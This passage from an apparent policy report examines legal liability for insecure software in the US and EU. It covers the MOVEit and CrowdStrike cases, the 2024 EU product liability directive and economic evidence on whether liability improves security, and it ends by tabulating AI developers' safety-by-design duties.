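The hospital's patients never accepted the licence, so it doesn't bind them, but the economic loss rule limits what they can claim. Under this rule, people generally can't use tort law (the law of wrongs outside contract) to recover money they lost without injury or damage to property. If a lorry's brakes fail and it hits a shop, the shop's owner can claim for the broken wall, but the café next door usually can't claim for the week's trade it loses because the police close the street. Courts adopted the rule partly because such losses spread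 without limit and partly because they expect businesses to divide the risk by contract. Insecure software mostly causes losses like the café's, such as halted work and the cost of cleaning up. As a result, people outside the contract often have no claim in tort, while the buyer has given up its claim by accepting the licence.

Strict liability would help victims, but it has traditionally applied to products, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether software is one. The EU's 1985 directive on product liability covered "movables" and electricity. According to Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, commentators argued that the directive covered software because it came on a floppy disk or CD, but this argument weakened once people downloaded their programs. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that wrong health advice in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective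 product, so a physical carrier was not enough to bring the information it carried under the directive.

The victim must also prove what caused the loss. The harm nearly always involves a criminal who exploited the flaw, and *Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things* lists this among the reasons many American scholars doubted that such claims could succeed. Someone whose bank details turn up for sale may also have been in five other breaches, which makes it hard to show where the details came from. Proof is a problem for ordinary products too. According to European Commission figures cited in *Notwendiges System-Update* (2022), a paper by the German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), 53% of rejected product liability claims failed because the claimant could not prove the defect or its link to the damage.

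None of these barriers is absolute. Some of the claims against Progress Software over MOVEit, for example, survived the company's attempt to have them dismissed. But a software maker with good lawyers can raise several of them, and the victim has to get past every one.

### The American proposal

The Biden administration's 2023 strategy made a politically bold proposal for software liability, softened by a safe harbour. *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024) repeats a description of the subject as the "third rail of cybersecurity policy". The strategy's implementation plan was more modest, and called for a symposium for legal scholars to explore possible designs.

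The Atlantic Council surveyed 123 articles on software liability and found that proposals often require both that the maker failed to meet a standard and that the insecurity then became evident, for example through an attack. Most of the argument is about the standard. *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability* (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2024) starts from the fact that software will never be perfect, so a law that punished every flaw would punish every maker.

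In *Standards for Software Liability*, Jim Dempsey asks "How buggy is too buggy?" and proposes a two-part answer. The first part is a minimum set of rules for the product itself, like a building code. He would draw these rules from existing definitions of software defects, including a list of common weaknesses that the research organisation MITRE maintains under a government contract. The second part covers flaws those rules don't cover, for which a maker could limit its liability by showing that it had followed a good development process.

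MOVEit shows why the order matters. With a safe harbour alone, Progress might have escaped liability by showing that it trained its programmers well. It could not have done so if the floor included SQL injection, which is on MITRE's list. But buffer overflows are also on the list, and almost every large program in C or C++ contains some. Lawmakers would therefore have to choose the weaknesses that a maker can cheaply rule out, and revise the choice as tools improve.

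Chinmayi Sharma, a legal scholar, would base liability for insecure software on product liability law instead of negligence. The Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023) summarises her argument that this would give makers better incentives and help with the gap in knowledge between makers and victims. A negligence claim depends on how the maker behaved, which only the maker fully knows, while a defect claim depends on the program, which an outside expert can at least examine. In a case over MOVEit, an expert could point to the missing prepared statements and show that a safer design was available for free.

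Another design treats software development as a profession, like medicine or accountancy. A court would ask what a competent developer would have done, and only people who dealt with the maker directly, or nearly so, could sue. That restriction keeps the number of claims manageable, but it excludes the bank customers in the MOVEit case, the people the economic argument for liability was mainly about.

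Safe harbours are the part of the package that software makers like. An article in Lawfare compares them with American copyright law, which protects online services that remove infringing material when notified. Nearly all services comply because they value the certainty. But a copyright notice is easy to act on and check. A safe harbour for secure development would grant immunity for following a process, and the official frameworks for such processes offer little evidence that the processes work.

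Few of these proposals address how much a liable software maker would owe. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, criticizes American proposals for concentrating on the standard of care and neglecting what happens once a court finds a maker liable. The MOVEit breach affected more than 40 million people, according to Dark Reading's *Software Security*. The settlement by Bank of America and EY came to a gross $12.50 per person. At that rate, 40 million people would be owed $500 million, or 72% of the 2023 revenue of Progress, MOVEit's maker. Progress had $15 million of insurance. A law that produced such awards would bankrupt some makers before most victims were paid, so a workable scheme probably needs a cap on awards, compulsory insurance or both.

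Steven Lipner, the co-creator of Microsoft's secure development process, agreed in *Incentives for Improving Software Security* (2024) that responsibility should move away from users, but argued that lawsuits were the wrong way to do it. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their development processes, building on President Biden's 2021 executive order. That alternative has also fared badly, since the government cancelled the compulsory attestation form in January 2026.

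No bill to create the federal regime appears to have been introduced. Musser was still writing about proposals in September 2025, two and a half years after the strategy, and the Trump administration's 2026 strategy dropped the idea. Some states, starting with Ohio in 2018, have enacted their own safe harbours, which protect breached organisations that followed a recognised security framework. These laws don't create the new liability for software makers that the federal plan paired with its safe harbour.

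### CrowdStrike, SolarWinds and the Federal Trade Commission

Without new legislation, victims and regulators have had to rely on existing law. The largest test began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No attacker was involved, but a customer suing over the crash faces most of the same barriers as one suing over an attack.

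Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, put its losses at more than $500 million and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia. It argued that CrowdStrike would have caught the error by testing the update on a single computer. CrowdStrike replied that the economic loss rule barred the claims and that its contract limited its liability to single-digit millions of dollars. In May 2025 the judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. Gross negligence is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness, but a contractual limit generally doesn't protect a company that commits it. No verdict appears to have followed.

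Delta's passengers, like the bank customers in the MOVEit breach, had no contract with the software's maker. In June 2025, a federal judge dismissed a class action by airline passengers against CrowdStrike, ruling that the law deregulating air travel blocked their claims. The US government also investigated Delta and closed that inquiry in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

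Some customers may have received compensation privately. United Airlines has claimed on its cyber insurance for the same outage, but the insurer says third parties have already compensated the airline in full and is refusing to pay (Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*). That is an insurer's argument in a lawsuit, and the third parties may not include any software maker. Still, large customers can sometimes negotiate compensation that never appears in court records, so it is hard to know how much software makers actually pay.

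In a narrower case, the Securities and Exchange Commission accused SolarWinds and its security chief in October 2023 of misleading investors about how weak the company's security was before the 2020 attack. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but kept the fraud claims about a security statement on the company's website. The commission dropped the rest in November 2025. Even if the commission had won, SolarWinds would have been liable for describing its security falsely, not for having poor security. Software makers could avoid that kind of liability by saying less about their security, which conflicts with the government's aim of getting them to publish pledges and progress reports.

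The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has come closer to regulating the product itself. In 2017 it sued the router and camera maker D-Link over basic security failures. A judge dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not identified any consumer actually harmed by D-Link's practices, but let some of the deception claims continue. D-Link settled in 2019, agreeing to carry out threat modelling, test its products for vulnerabilities before release, and accept outside assessments for ten years. The settlement imposed a design-stage duty with more checking than the federal attestation form ever had, but it applied to only one company. D-Link paid no fine and its customers received nothing. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind.

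The government has the best legal position of any software customer because it can rely on the False Claims Act and similar state laws, while a private hospital, for example, has no equivalent. In 2019 Cisco paid $8.6 million to settle claims under these laws that it had sold public agencies video surveillance software with a known flaw. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over similar allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with vulnerable software. The Justice Department maintained in the Illumina case that it did not matter whether anyone had broken into the machines.

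### The new EU directive

The EU has changed its liability law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 version and settles a long-running dispute over whether software is a product. It covers software, including AI systems, whether customers install it, download it or use it as an online service. Like the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive exempts volunteers' open-source software but not the companies that build it into commercial products.

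The directive removes several of the barriers that protect makers in the United States:

- **Contract.** A maker can't use a licence to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person.
- **Criminals.** A maker's liability doesn't shrink because a third party exploited the flaw. It can shrink if the victim negligently failed to install an available update.
- **Updates.** A maker can't defend itself by showing that the product was safe when sold, if the defect is a lack of security updates that it was able to supply.
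- **Proof.** Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

Wagner argues that the directive's rule on updates amounts to a duty to provide them, because a company must pay for the harm caused by a missing update. Wagner therefore finds it baffling that the preamble says the directive imposes no such obligation. The duty could outlast the Cyber Resilience Act's usual five-year minimum support period, since claims remain possible for ten years after a product goes on the market. A maker that stopped supporting a door lock after five years might comply with the Act and still lose a lawsuit in the seventh year, if the public was entitled to expect the lock to stay safe for longer.

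Courts must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once the Act's design duties begin in December 2027, a breach could therefore support a victim's claim as well as a regulator's case. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. vzbv had argued that the maker should instead have to disprove the defect, because the maker has the information and the money to investigate.

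Wagner argues that lawmakers are partly misleading when they call this liability without fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a court can hardly decide how much safety that is without weighing the cost of a precaution against the risk it would remove, much as it would in a negligence case. One undiscovered buffer overflow in a million lines of careful code might not make a program defective, but a database command built from a visitor's text probably would.

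Makers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, whether or not the maker had it. AI tools that find decades-old flaws will make this defence harder to use, because a maker can hardly call a flaw undiscoverable if a tool on general sale would have found it.

The more serious limit is that the directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of private data.

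| Event | Main loss | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| A hacked heater starts a fire at home | Injury, burned furniture | Yes |
| Malicious software wipes a family's photos | Private data | Yes for recovery costs; national law decides on distress |
| Criminals copy bank customers' records, as with MOVEit | Privacy | No |
| A faulty update grounds an airline | Business income | No |
| Hijacked cameras knock a website offline | Business income | No |

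The directive therefore doesn't cover data theft, the most familiar harm from insecure software. Victims may have a claim under EU data protection law, but usually against the organisation that held their data, not the maker of its software. Wagner expects even the new protection for private data to matter little, because people can often restore lost files from a copy and the rest mostly have sentimental value.

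This narrow scope may help explain why the directive passed so easily. Wagner calls it a mystery that industry gave up, apparently without resistance, hard-won protections such as the option for countries to cap damages. He suggests that the surge in claims that companies feared in 1985 never came, and that many consumer goods now come from China, so European industry had less to defend.

### Which countries are ready?

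The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 rules continue to apply to products on the market by then. Each member state must write the directive into national law.

Germany has done so, though late, with a bill modernising its product liability law. Parliament scheduled a vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the bill passed that week, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release on behalf of the governing coalition. The new rules take effect on 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

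Austria will miss the deadline. Its draft was open for comment until 12 November, and by 4 December the government had still not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive doesn't normally create duties for private companies until a country adopts it, so an Austrian harmed by a new product in the meantime would have to rely on existing law or try to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

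### A hacked lock and a burglary

In a fact sheet, vzbv (2020) imagined a woman called Jennifer whose networked door lock opened for a burglar. The shop sent her to the manufacturer, which sent her back and suggested that another device in her home might have caused the fault. She couldn't prove that either company was to blame, so she bore the loss.

Suppose households in Atlanta and Munich each buy the same new smart lock in January 2027. Its server doesn't check who sends the command to open the door. The maker learns of the flaw and does nothing for six months. A burglar then uses the flaw to enter both homes. In each, he breaks a cabinet worth 400 in local currency and takes a laptop worth 1,500.

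The owner in Atlanta has some advantages over a MOVEit victim. A lock is clearly a product, the loss involves physical property, and a lock's maker should foresee burglars. But the app's terms may limit claims or send them to private arbitration. If the case reaches court, the owner will probably need an expert to show that the design was defective and that the burglar got in through the flaw, not with a stolen code. The expert would cost more than the laptop, so the claim makes financial sense only if many owners can sue together or somebody has been badly hurt.

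The FTC might act instead, as it did against the smart-lock maker Tapplock in 2020. Tapplock had advertised its locks as "unbreakable", but one researcher opened a lock by unscrewing its back, and others found ways in through its software. The company agreed to run a security programme with outside assessments but did not have to compensate its customers.

In Munich, the app's terms can't remove the owner's right to claim. The court can order the maker to produce the lock's records, and will presume a defect if the maker refuses. In deciding whether the lock is defective, the court must consider that the lock's purpose is to prevent this kind of damage. The maker owes no less because a burglar committed the crime or because a later update might have introduced the flaw. The owner should recover the €400 for the cabinet. That claim would have failed under the 1985 directive, which excluded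 property damage below €500.

Compensation for the laptop is less certain, because the directive covers "damage to, or destruction of" property, and a stolen laptop is neither damaged nor destroyed. In 2022, vzbv pointed out this gap using almost the same example and asked lawmakers to add the word "theft", but they did not. A court might still treat the loss of a possession as damage, since the owner is no better off than if the burglar had smashed it. Until a court does, the Munich owner can count on recovering less than a quarter of the €1,900 loss.

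### How much of the shift is law?

Legal liability for insecure software has hardly shifted in the United States. Liability for software makers is still a set of academic proposals, and the companies that have paid for insecure products did so mainly under a law that protects the government's own money. The EU has changed its law, but no software maker owes anything under it yet, and the change would not have helped the victims of MOVEit or the businesses that lost money in the CrowdStrike outage.

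Evidence about how the directive works will arrive slowly, because someone must first buy a new product, suffer harm, sue and take the case through the courts. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database and evaluate the directive by December 2030. Makers and their insurers may react sooner, since they must set prices before they know how judges will rule.

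## Would liability make software safer?

No country has yet made software makers pay for most of the harm caused by flaws in their products, so nobody has measured the effect of full liability. The substitutes are economic theory, which predicts how makers would respond if they had to pay, and studies of milder pressures on companies and of liability for other products.

### How much care does a maker owe?

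In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner had been careless in leaving a barge unattended before it broke loose and sank. He compared the burden of the precaution (*B*) with the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the loss (*L*). Under the Hand test, as lawyers now call it, someone who skips a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Economists usually compare a precaution's cost with only the harm that precaution would prevent. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* gives the example of a $1,000 precaution that lowers the chance of a $100,000 harm by 3 percentage points. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents an expected $3,000 of harm.

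Suppose a company sells a file-transfer program, and a breach would cost its customers and the people whose data they hold $50 million. The company considers two precautions, one after the other:

| Precaution | Cost per year | Yearly chance of a breach | Expected loss prevented | Owed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared statements for all database commands | $200,000 | Falls from 2% to 0.5% | $750,000 | Yes |
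| A rewrite in a memory-safe language | $3 million | Falls from 0.5% to 0.3% | $100,000 | No |

If the company had to pay only $2 million of the loss, prepared statements would save it an expected $30,000 a year, much less than they cost, so it would leave them out. If it had to pay the full $50 million, it would use them.

In this example, the company makes the same choice under negligence and strict liability. The rules differ in who pays for the breaches that still happen, which cost an expected $250,000 a year. The company pays under strict liability, while the victims pay under negligence because the company has taken all the care it owed. The Atlantic Council found little sign that scholars are converging on either rule for software.

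The probability of a breach is the hardest number to estimate. Attackers look for badly built software, whereas storms hit barges regardless of how well they are tied, so the chance of a breach changes with attackers' tools and targets. The rewrite would be worth its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of a breach by more than 6 percentage points ($3 million ÷ $50 million). Better AI tools for attackers could therefore change the precautions expected of a careful maker within a few months, long before a court hears the case.

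### When the maker can't pay

The Hand calculation assumes that the maker can pay for the whole loss. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when it can't. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. They therefore take too little care and may engage in activities too dangerous to be worthwhile.

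If the file-transfer company has only $12 million, its expected yearly costs are:

| | With prepared statements | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $200,000 + (0.5% × $12 million) = $260,000 | 2% × $12 million = $240,000 |
| Negligence | $200,000 | 2% × $12 million = $240,000 |

Under strict liability the company saves $20,000 by leaving the flaw in, but under negligence it saves $40,000 by preventing it, because taking proper care frees it from all liability. If the company had less than $10 million, it would skip the precaution under either rule. Shavell proved that, more generally, negligence keeps some underfunded companies careful when strict liability would not.

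This is a practical problem for software because a small company can sell a program to thousands of organisations. Even Progress, a much larger company, was insured for only a small part of what full compensation for the MOVEit breach would have cost.

Companies with few assets have little reason to solve this problem by buying more insurance. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have borne. Insurance can also make a company less careful unless the insurer adjusts the premium to the company's precautions. Shavell noted that insurers can do this fairly easily for safety equipment but not for behaviour, such as how well a power company trains its staff. By the same reasoning, an insurer could check whether a software maker uses a memory-safe language but would struggle to judge the quality of its threat model.

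### When customers don't install patches

Unlike a barge owner, who controls most of the precautions, a software maker depends on its customers to install patches. August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, built a mathematical model of this problem. Installing a patch takes time and money, so some customers don't do it. Their unpatched systems endanger other customers, for example by spreading an infection. The maker sets the price and, in the long-run version of the model, decides how much to spend on security.

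August and Tunca compared three policies. The maker could pay for customers' losses from zero-day attacks. It could pay some or all of customers' patching costs. Or the government could set a minimum standard for the maker's spending on security. The best policy in the long run depends on how likely attackers are to find a flaw first:

| Policy | Zero-days unlikely | Zero-days likely |
|---|---|---|
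| Maker pays for losses | Can increase security spending and overall welfare | Ineffective |
| Maker pays for patching | Paying the full cost can be best for this policy | Paying part of the cost helps if patching is cheap, but not if it is expensive |
| Government standard | Can be better than either kind of liability | Less effective than sharing patching costs, if patching isn't too expensive |

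When a patch usually arrives before the attackers, a software maker can leave much of the work of staying safe to its customers and has too little reason to write secure code. A standard corrects this. When zero-days are common, patching can't remove the risk from them, and a standard helps less, according to a passage from the research quoted by the blog flyingpenguin. Sharing patching costs still helps because it gets more customers to protect themselves, and one another, against the other attacks. In *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, a short summary of the research, August and Tunca suggest that makers could offer a discount to customers who agree to patch promptly.

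Making the maker pay for losses can do harm. August and Tunca found that the maker tends to raise its price, so that fewer people use the program and the maker owes less. In a hypothetical example of how this could happen, a program is worth $1,000 a year to each of 100 hospitals and $400 to each of 130 clinics. A hospital's expected loss from attacks is $200 and a clinic's is $20. The maker charges everyone the same price.

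- **Customers bear their losses.** The maker can charge $380 and sell to all 230, earning $87,400, or charge $800 and sell only to hospitals, earning $80,000. It sells to everyone.
- **The maker bears the losses.** It can charge $400 and earn $92,000, minus $22,600 in compensation, which leaves $69,400. Or it can charge $1,000, sell only to hospitals and keep $80,000 after compensation. The clinics lose the program, although each of them would have gained more from it than it risked.

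The model is a reason to be cautious about liability, but it doesn't settle the question for MOVEit. It examines liability that compensates the software's users, who can allow for their own risk when they decide what to pay. The model leaves out people like the bank customers in the MOVEit breach, who never bought the program. Its result also depends on how common zero-days are, and VulnCheck's figures suggest both of the model's cases matter.

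### Did breach-notification laws reduce identity theft?

The best-studied legal pressure related to software security falls on organisations that hold personal data rather than on software makers. Since 2003, American states have passed laws requiring these organisations to tell people when their data is stolen. These laws don't normally require compensation for the breach itself, but they make a breach more expensive through postage, call centres and bad publicity.

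In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that these state laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%. Because states adopted the laws at different times, the researchers could compare the change in reported identity theft in states that had just adopted one with the change in states that had not. Their data ran from 2002 to 2009, by the end of which 45 states had a law. They adjusted for factors such as unemployment and other fraud.

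A longer working version by Romanosky and colleagues put the figure at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%. When they measured thefts per person instead of percentage changes, the fall was about 4% and only marginally significant. An earlier version, with data up to 2007, found a fall of just 2%, according to the security specialist Bruce Schneier in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. The effect is therefore probably real but small, and the estimate is sensitive to the method.

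The effect may be larger for the thefts the laws could prevent. Romanosky and colleagues describe their result as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but they measured all reported identity theft. If breaches caused 30% of it, a 5.7% fall in the total would require a 19% fall in thefts caused by breaches (5.7 ÷ 30). That would be impressive for laws that mostly require notification letters, and surprising, since 44% of identity theft victims in one survey had ignored such letters.

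The study can't show whether the effect came from organisations improving their security or from people protecting themselves after a warning. Most of the effect seems to have appeared about a year after a law came into force, and there was no clear effect after 18 months. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that people may have paid attention to the first letters and then become used to them. If so, the laws did little to improve security.

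The researchers also tested whether laws worked better if they required notification in more cases, covered more organisations and let people sue. They detected no additional effect from these stricter laws. This is weak evidence against liability, because only about ten states had such laws, and people could sue over violations of the notification law, not over the poor security that led to the breach.

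*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still calls the effectiveness of these laws "far from settled". Another study, described in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, criticises scholars for treating the laws as if they were alike, when they differ in who can enforce them and who must be notified.

### Do makers respond to bad publicity?

Two groups of studies concern software makers themselves, although the pressure comes from publicity instead of liability. Telang and Wattal (2007) found that a software maker's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when somebody announced a vulnerability in its products. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $60 million, which would pay for a great deal of security work.

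But a fall in the share price measures what investors expect, not what the maker does next. The fall may also be brief. A study of privacy breaches, cited by Romanosky and colleagues, also found a 0.6% fall on the day of the announcement, but it soon disappeared. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach of more than 47 million customer records, or under $4 per record, and a year later its quarterly profit was up 47%.

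The other group of studies concerns disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw often gives the maker a deadline, such as 90 days, and then publishes the flaw whether or not the maker has fixed it. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested whether disclosure leads makers to patch faster, using flaws from 2001 to 2003 listed in the US National Vulnerability Database. They estimated that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

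Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted how long the flaws in the team's data went unpatched and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. The blog and the team could both be right, because flaws published immediately may differ from those reported privately. Unlike a simple plot, a statistical model can adjust for some of these differences, such as severity.

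This evidence comes closest to showing that outside pressure changes what software makers do, but it covers only how fast they repair flaws, not whether they avoid creating them. More pressure also doesn't always help. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis of 473 exploited vulnerabilities by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute. When somebody published working attack code before a patch existed, criminals gained a head start and companies showed no greater urgency in fixing the flaw.

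### Could insurers act as regulators?

If software makers were liable, most would probably buy insurance, and their insurers would have a reason to demand better security. Insurers already collect data on claims from the organisations that run software, and could use similar data to charge careless makers more.

Nobody has shown that insurers have improved software makers' products in this way. Insuring a software maker would be harder than insuring a software customer, because one flaw can produce claims from thousands of organisations at once. Insurers would also need a way to inspect how a maker writes code, because without inspection, cover could make the maker less careful, as in Shavell's model. An insurer that relied only on past claims might also adjust its prices too late when attackers change their methods.

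Woods (2023) examined a voluntary alternative, the cyber warranty, in which a maker promises to pay a customer after a breach. A maker that promised $1 million for any breach would have good reason to build a secure product, and buyers could treat the promise as a sign of quality. But a warranty full of exceptions would cost the maker little, and buyers would learn little from it. A promise to customers also wouldn't compensate other people whose data those customers hold.

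### Has liability made other products safer?

Companies have faced liability for most physical products for decades. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell compared the benefits and costs of this liability and concluded that the case for it is weak for many widely sold products, such as cars and drugs.

Polinsky and Shavell argued that widely sold products would be fairly safe without liability, because customers avoid dangerous ones and regulators set rules. Only the safety that liability adds should therefore count in its favour. They found no measurable increase in safety from liability for any of the several widely sold products that researchers had studied. Many victims also have insurance that pays at least some of their losses. Liability's benefits are therefore modest, while victims and companies together spend more than a dollar on legal costs for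 every dollar a victim receives.

In a reply, the law professors Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) argued that Polinsky and Shavell had too little evidence for such a sweeping conclusion, and that the law has value because it lets injured people hold a company to account. Polinsky and Shavell, who had deliberately left fairness out of their calculation, defended their scepticism in a further reply.

Goldberg and Zipursky are right that studies of a handful of products can't settle whether liability makes other products safer. Liability's effect is also hard to detect when regulators already control a product closely. But Polinsky and Shavell's basic point is sound, because a law deserves credit only for the safety it adds.

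Their argument is a much weaker case against software liability than its conclusion suggests. It depends on customers being able to recognise and avoid dangerous products, which software buyers often can't do. They also considered the case for liability stronger when a company harms strangers, such as fishermen affected by an oil spill, because strangers can't punish the company by shopping elsewhere. The bank customers in the MOVEit breach and the websites that Mirai attacked were strangers in this sense.

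The argument does imply that liability adds less when regulation is strong. If the Cyber Resilience Act leads makers to prevent well-known flaws that cost little to prevent, lawsuits will add less in Europe than in the United States. High legal costs are also a serious problem when millions of people each lose a small amount.

### Does liability chill innovation?

Trade bodies have warned that liability would reduce innovation, but evidence from other industries suggests that the effect depends on how much liability companies face. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared manufacturers with different expected liability costs. At low to moderate costs, companies facing more liability did more research and introduced more new products. At very high costs, the relationship reversed. At the average level in their sample, liability increased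 research intensity by 15%.

One explanation is that companies spend money on designing safer products. Consistent with this, the effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing methods. But Viscusi and Moore measured research and new products, not injuries, and companies facing more liability may differ in other ways.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studies a sudden rise in liability risk, which makes the effect of liability easier to identify. Vitek, a company that made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. Other suppliers of plastics for implants then had reason to fear similar lawsuits. Galasso and Luo found that after the risk rose, innovation in implants fell sharply relative to innovation in other medical technology, but the suppliers'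 own patenting of plastics did not change significantly.

This case combines the judgment-proof problem with the chilling effect. The company that made the implants couldn't pay, so the victims sued a supplier that did only a tiny part of its business in implants. The supplier could protect itself by refusing to sell, which hurt the makers of other implants. Software makers also depend on outside components, many from volunteers who earn nothing from them. If a bankrupt maker's customers could sue those volunteers, some would stop sharing their code. The exemptions for volunteers in the EU directive and the 2023 American proposal are therefore sensible.

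*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study by Galasso and Luo of leading medical device companies, found that after a lawsuit, both the sued company and its competitors introduced fewer new products of the type involved. Other types of device were unaffected, and the companies did not patent less. Having fewer new products is a drawback, but it isn't necessarily bad overall if the missing products would have been dangerous.

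The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* raises the concern that courts that judge unfamiliar risks more harshly than familiar ones will discourage companies from introducing products that are safer overall but carry an unfamiliar risk. For example, a software maker might keep old code with known weaknesses because a court would blame the company more for a mistake in the replacement. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by having courts compare the total risks of the old and new designs.

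### Would it favour large companies?

The fixed costs of lawyers and testing would burden small companies most, as they do under the Cyber Resilience Act. But without further rules, liability also gives a poorly funded company an advantage over a richer competitor with an equally insecure product. This is the judgment-proof problem: a company with $1 million can lose at most $1 million however much harm it does, while Microsoft would have to pay in full.

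Lawmakers could remove this advantage by requiring every maker to hold a minimum level of assets or to buy insurance, but these usual remedies have drawbacks. Shavell (2005) showed that a minimum asset requirement keeps some dangerous companies out of the market but can also exclude companies with few assets whose products are worth having. Compulsory insurance is less crude if the insurer can recognise a careful small company and charge it less.

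Even with prepared statements, the expected loss in the file-transfer example is $250,000 a year. A start-up with annual sales of $300,000 could hardly afford insurance against all of it. Selling to fewer organisations or storing less sensitive data would reduce the possible loss and therefore the premium. Some small companies would still close, and in some cases that would be the right result, because customers and strangers had been bearing their risks. A cap on damages would save more of these companies by leaving victims with part of the loss.

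### Would makers stop looking for flaws?

A software maker that runs a scanning tool creates a record of the flaws it finds. If it then fails to fix one, a victim's lawyer can use the record to show that the maker knew about it. Liability might therefore lead makers to test less, write less down and share less with other companies.

Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect would be for software makers, but breach-notification laws offer indirect evidence. Reported breaches rose after states adopted these laws, and Romanosky and colleagues warn that this is partly because organisations had previously kept breaches to themselves. Companies hide bad news even without much liability, so the effect should be measured against the incomplete disclosure that already happens rather than against full disclosure.

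The liability rule also affects whether software makers look for flaws. If a maker is negligent only when it knew about a flaw, it benefits from not looking. If it is also negligent when a careful maker would have found the flaw, skipping a cheap scan becomes evidence of carelessness. Under strict liability, the maker pays for a defect whether or not it looked, so looking gives it a chance to fix the defect and avoid paying. Separate duties to test products and report attacks, like those in the Cyber Resilience Act, would also help.

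### How far does this carry over to software?

Some makers would probably prevent more flaws if they had to pay for the harm, but the theory and evidence aren't enough to estimate how many. The studies of notification and disclosure are about security but involve little or no liability. The product liability studies do involve damages, but mostly for physical injuries. So neither the 6.1% fall in identity theft nor the 15% increase in research is a sound forecast of how liability would affect software.

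Liability could work better or worse for software than it does for cars or heart valves. A maker can repair a program after selling it, so the threat of damages could still help customers who already have the product. But if liability made one maker's customers safer, attackers might move to another maker's.

The theoretical case for liability is clearest for inexpensive, well-known precautions that protect strangers. A court could apply the Hand test to prepared statements fairly easily, but it would find it much harder to decide whether a maker should have spent another month testing for unknown flaws. A rule limited to such precautions would leave many victims without compensation, but would be less likely to push liability costs to the very high levels at which Viscusi and Moore found that innovation suffers.

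*Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (Biczók, Romanosky and Liu, 2025) proposes a wider system for holding software makers accountable and considers how the CrowdStrike outage might have gone under that system. This exercise can expose gaps in the proposal, but it has to assume how the company would have responded, which is the point in dispute.

The EU's new directive offers a better but brief test. It covers connected heaters and locks but excludes most losses suffered by customers of business software. Researchers could compare flaws in the two groups before and after 9 December 2026, when the directive starts to apply. They would have about a year, because the Cyber Resilience Act's design duties will apply to both groups from December 2027, and many makers will already be preparing for them.

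## What safety-by-design duties do AI developers face, and are they being met?

For AI developers, safety by design means reducing harm through training, testing and default behaviour before they release a model. Governments have tried the same four kinds of duty with them as with other software makers. Most of these duties concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop these models.

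| Duty | Binding in December 2026? | What it prescribes | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | Process and disclosure | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | Process and disclosure | Nobody |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Process | Auditors the developers hire |
| US federal purchasing terms | Only on suppliers | Result and disclosure | The agency that buys |
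| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Process and disclosure | The EU's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, marking of AI output | Yes | Design feature | EU and national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Process and disclosure | State attorney general |
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | Yes | Design features | Users, who can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Process and disclosure | State officials |
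| EU product liability directive | From 9 December 2026 | Result | Courts |
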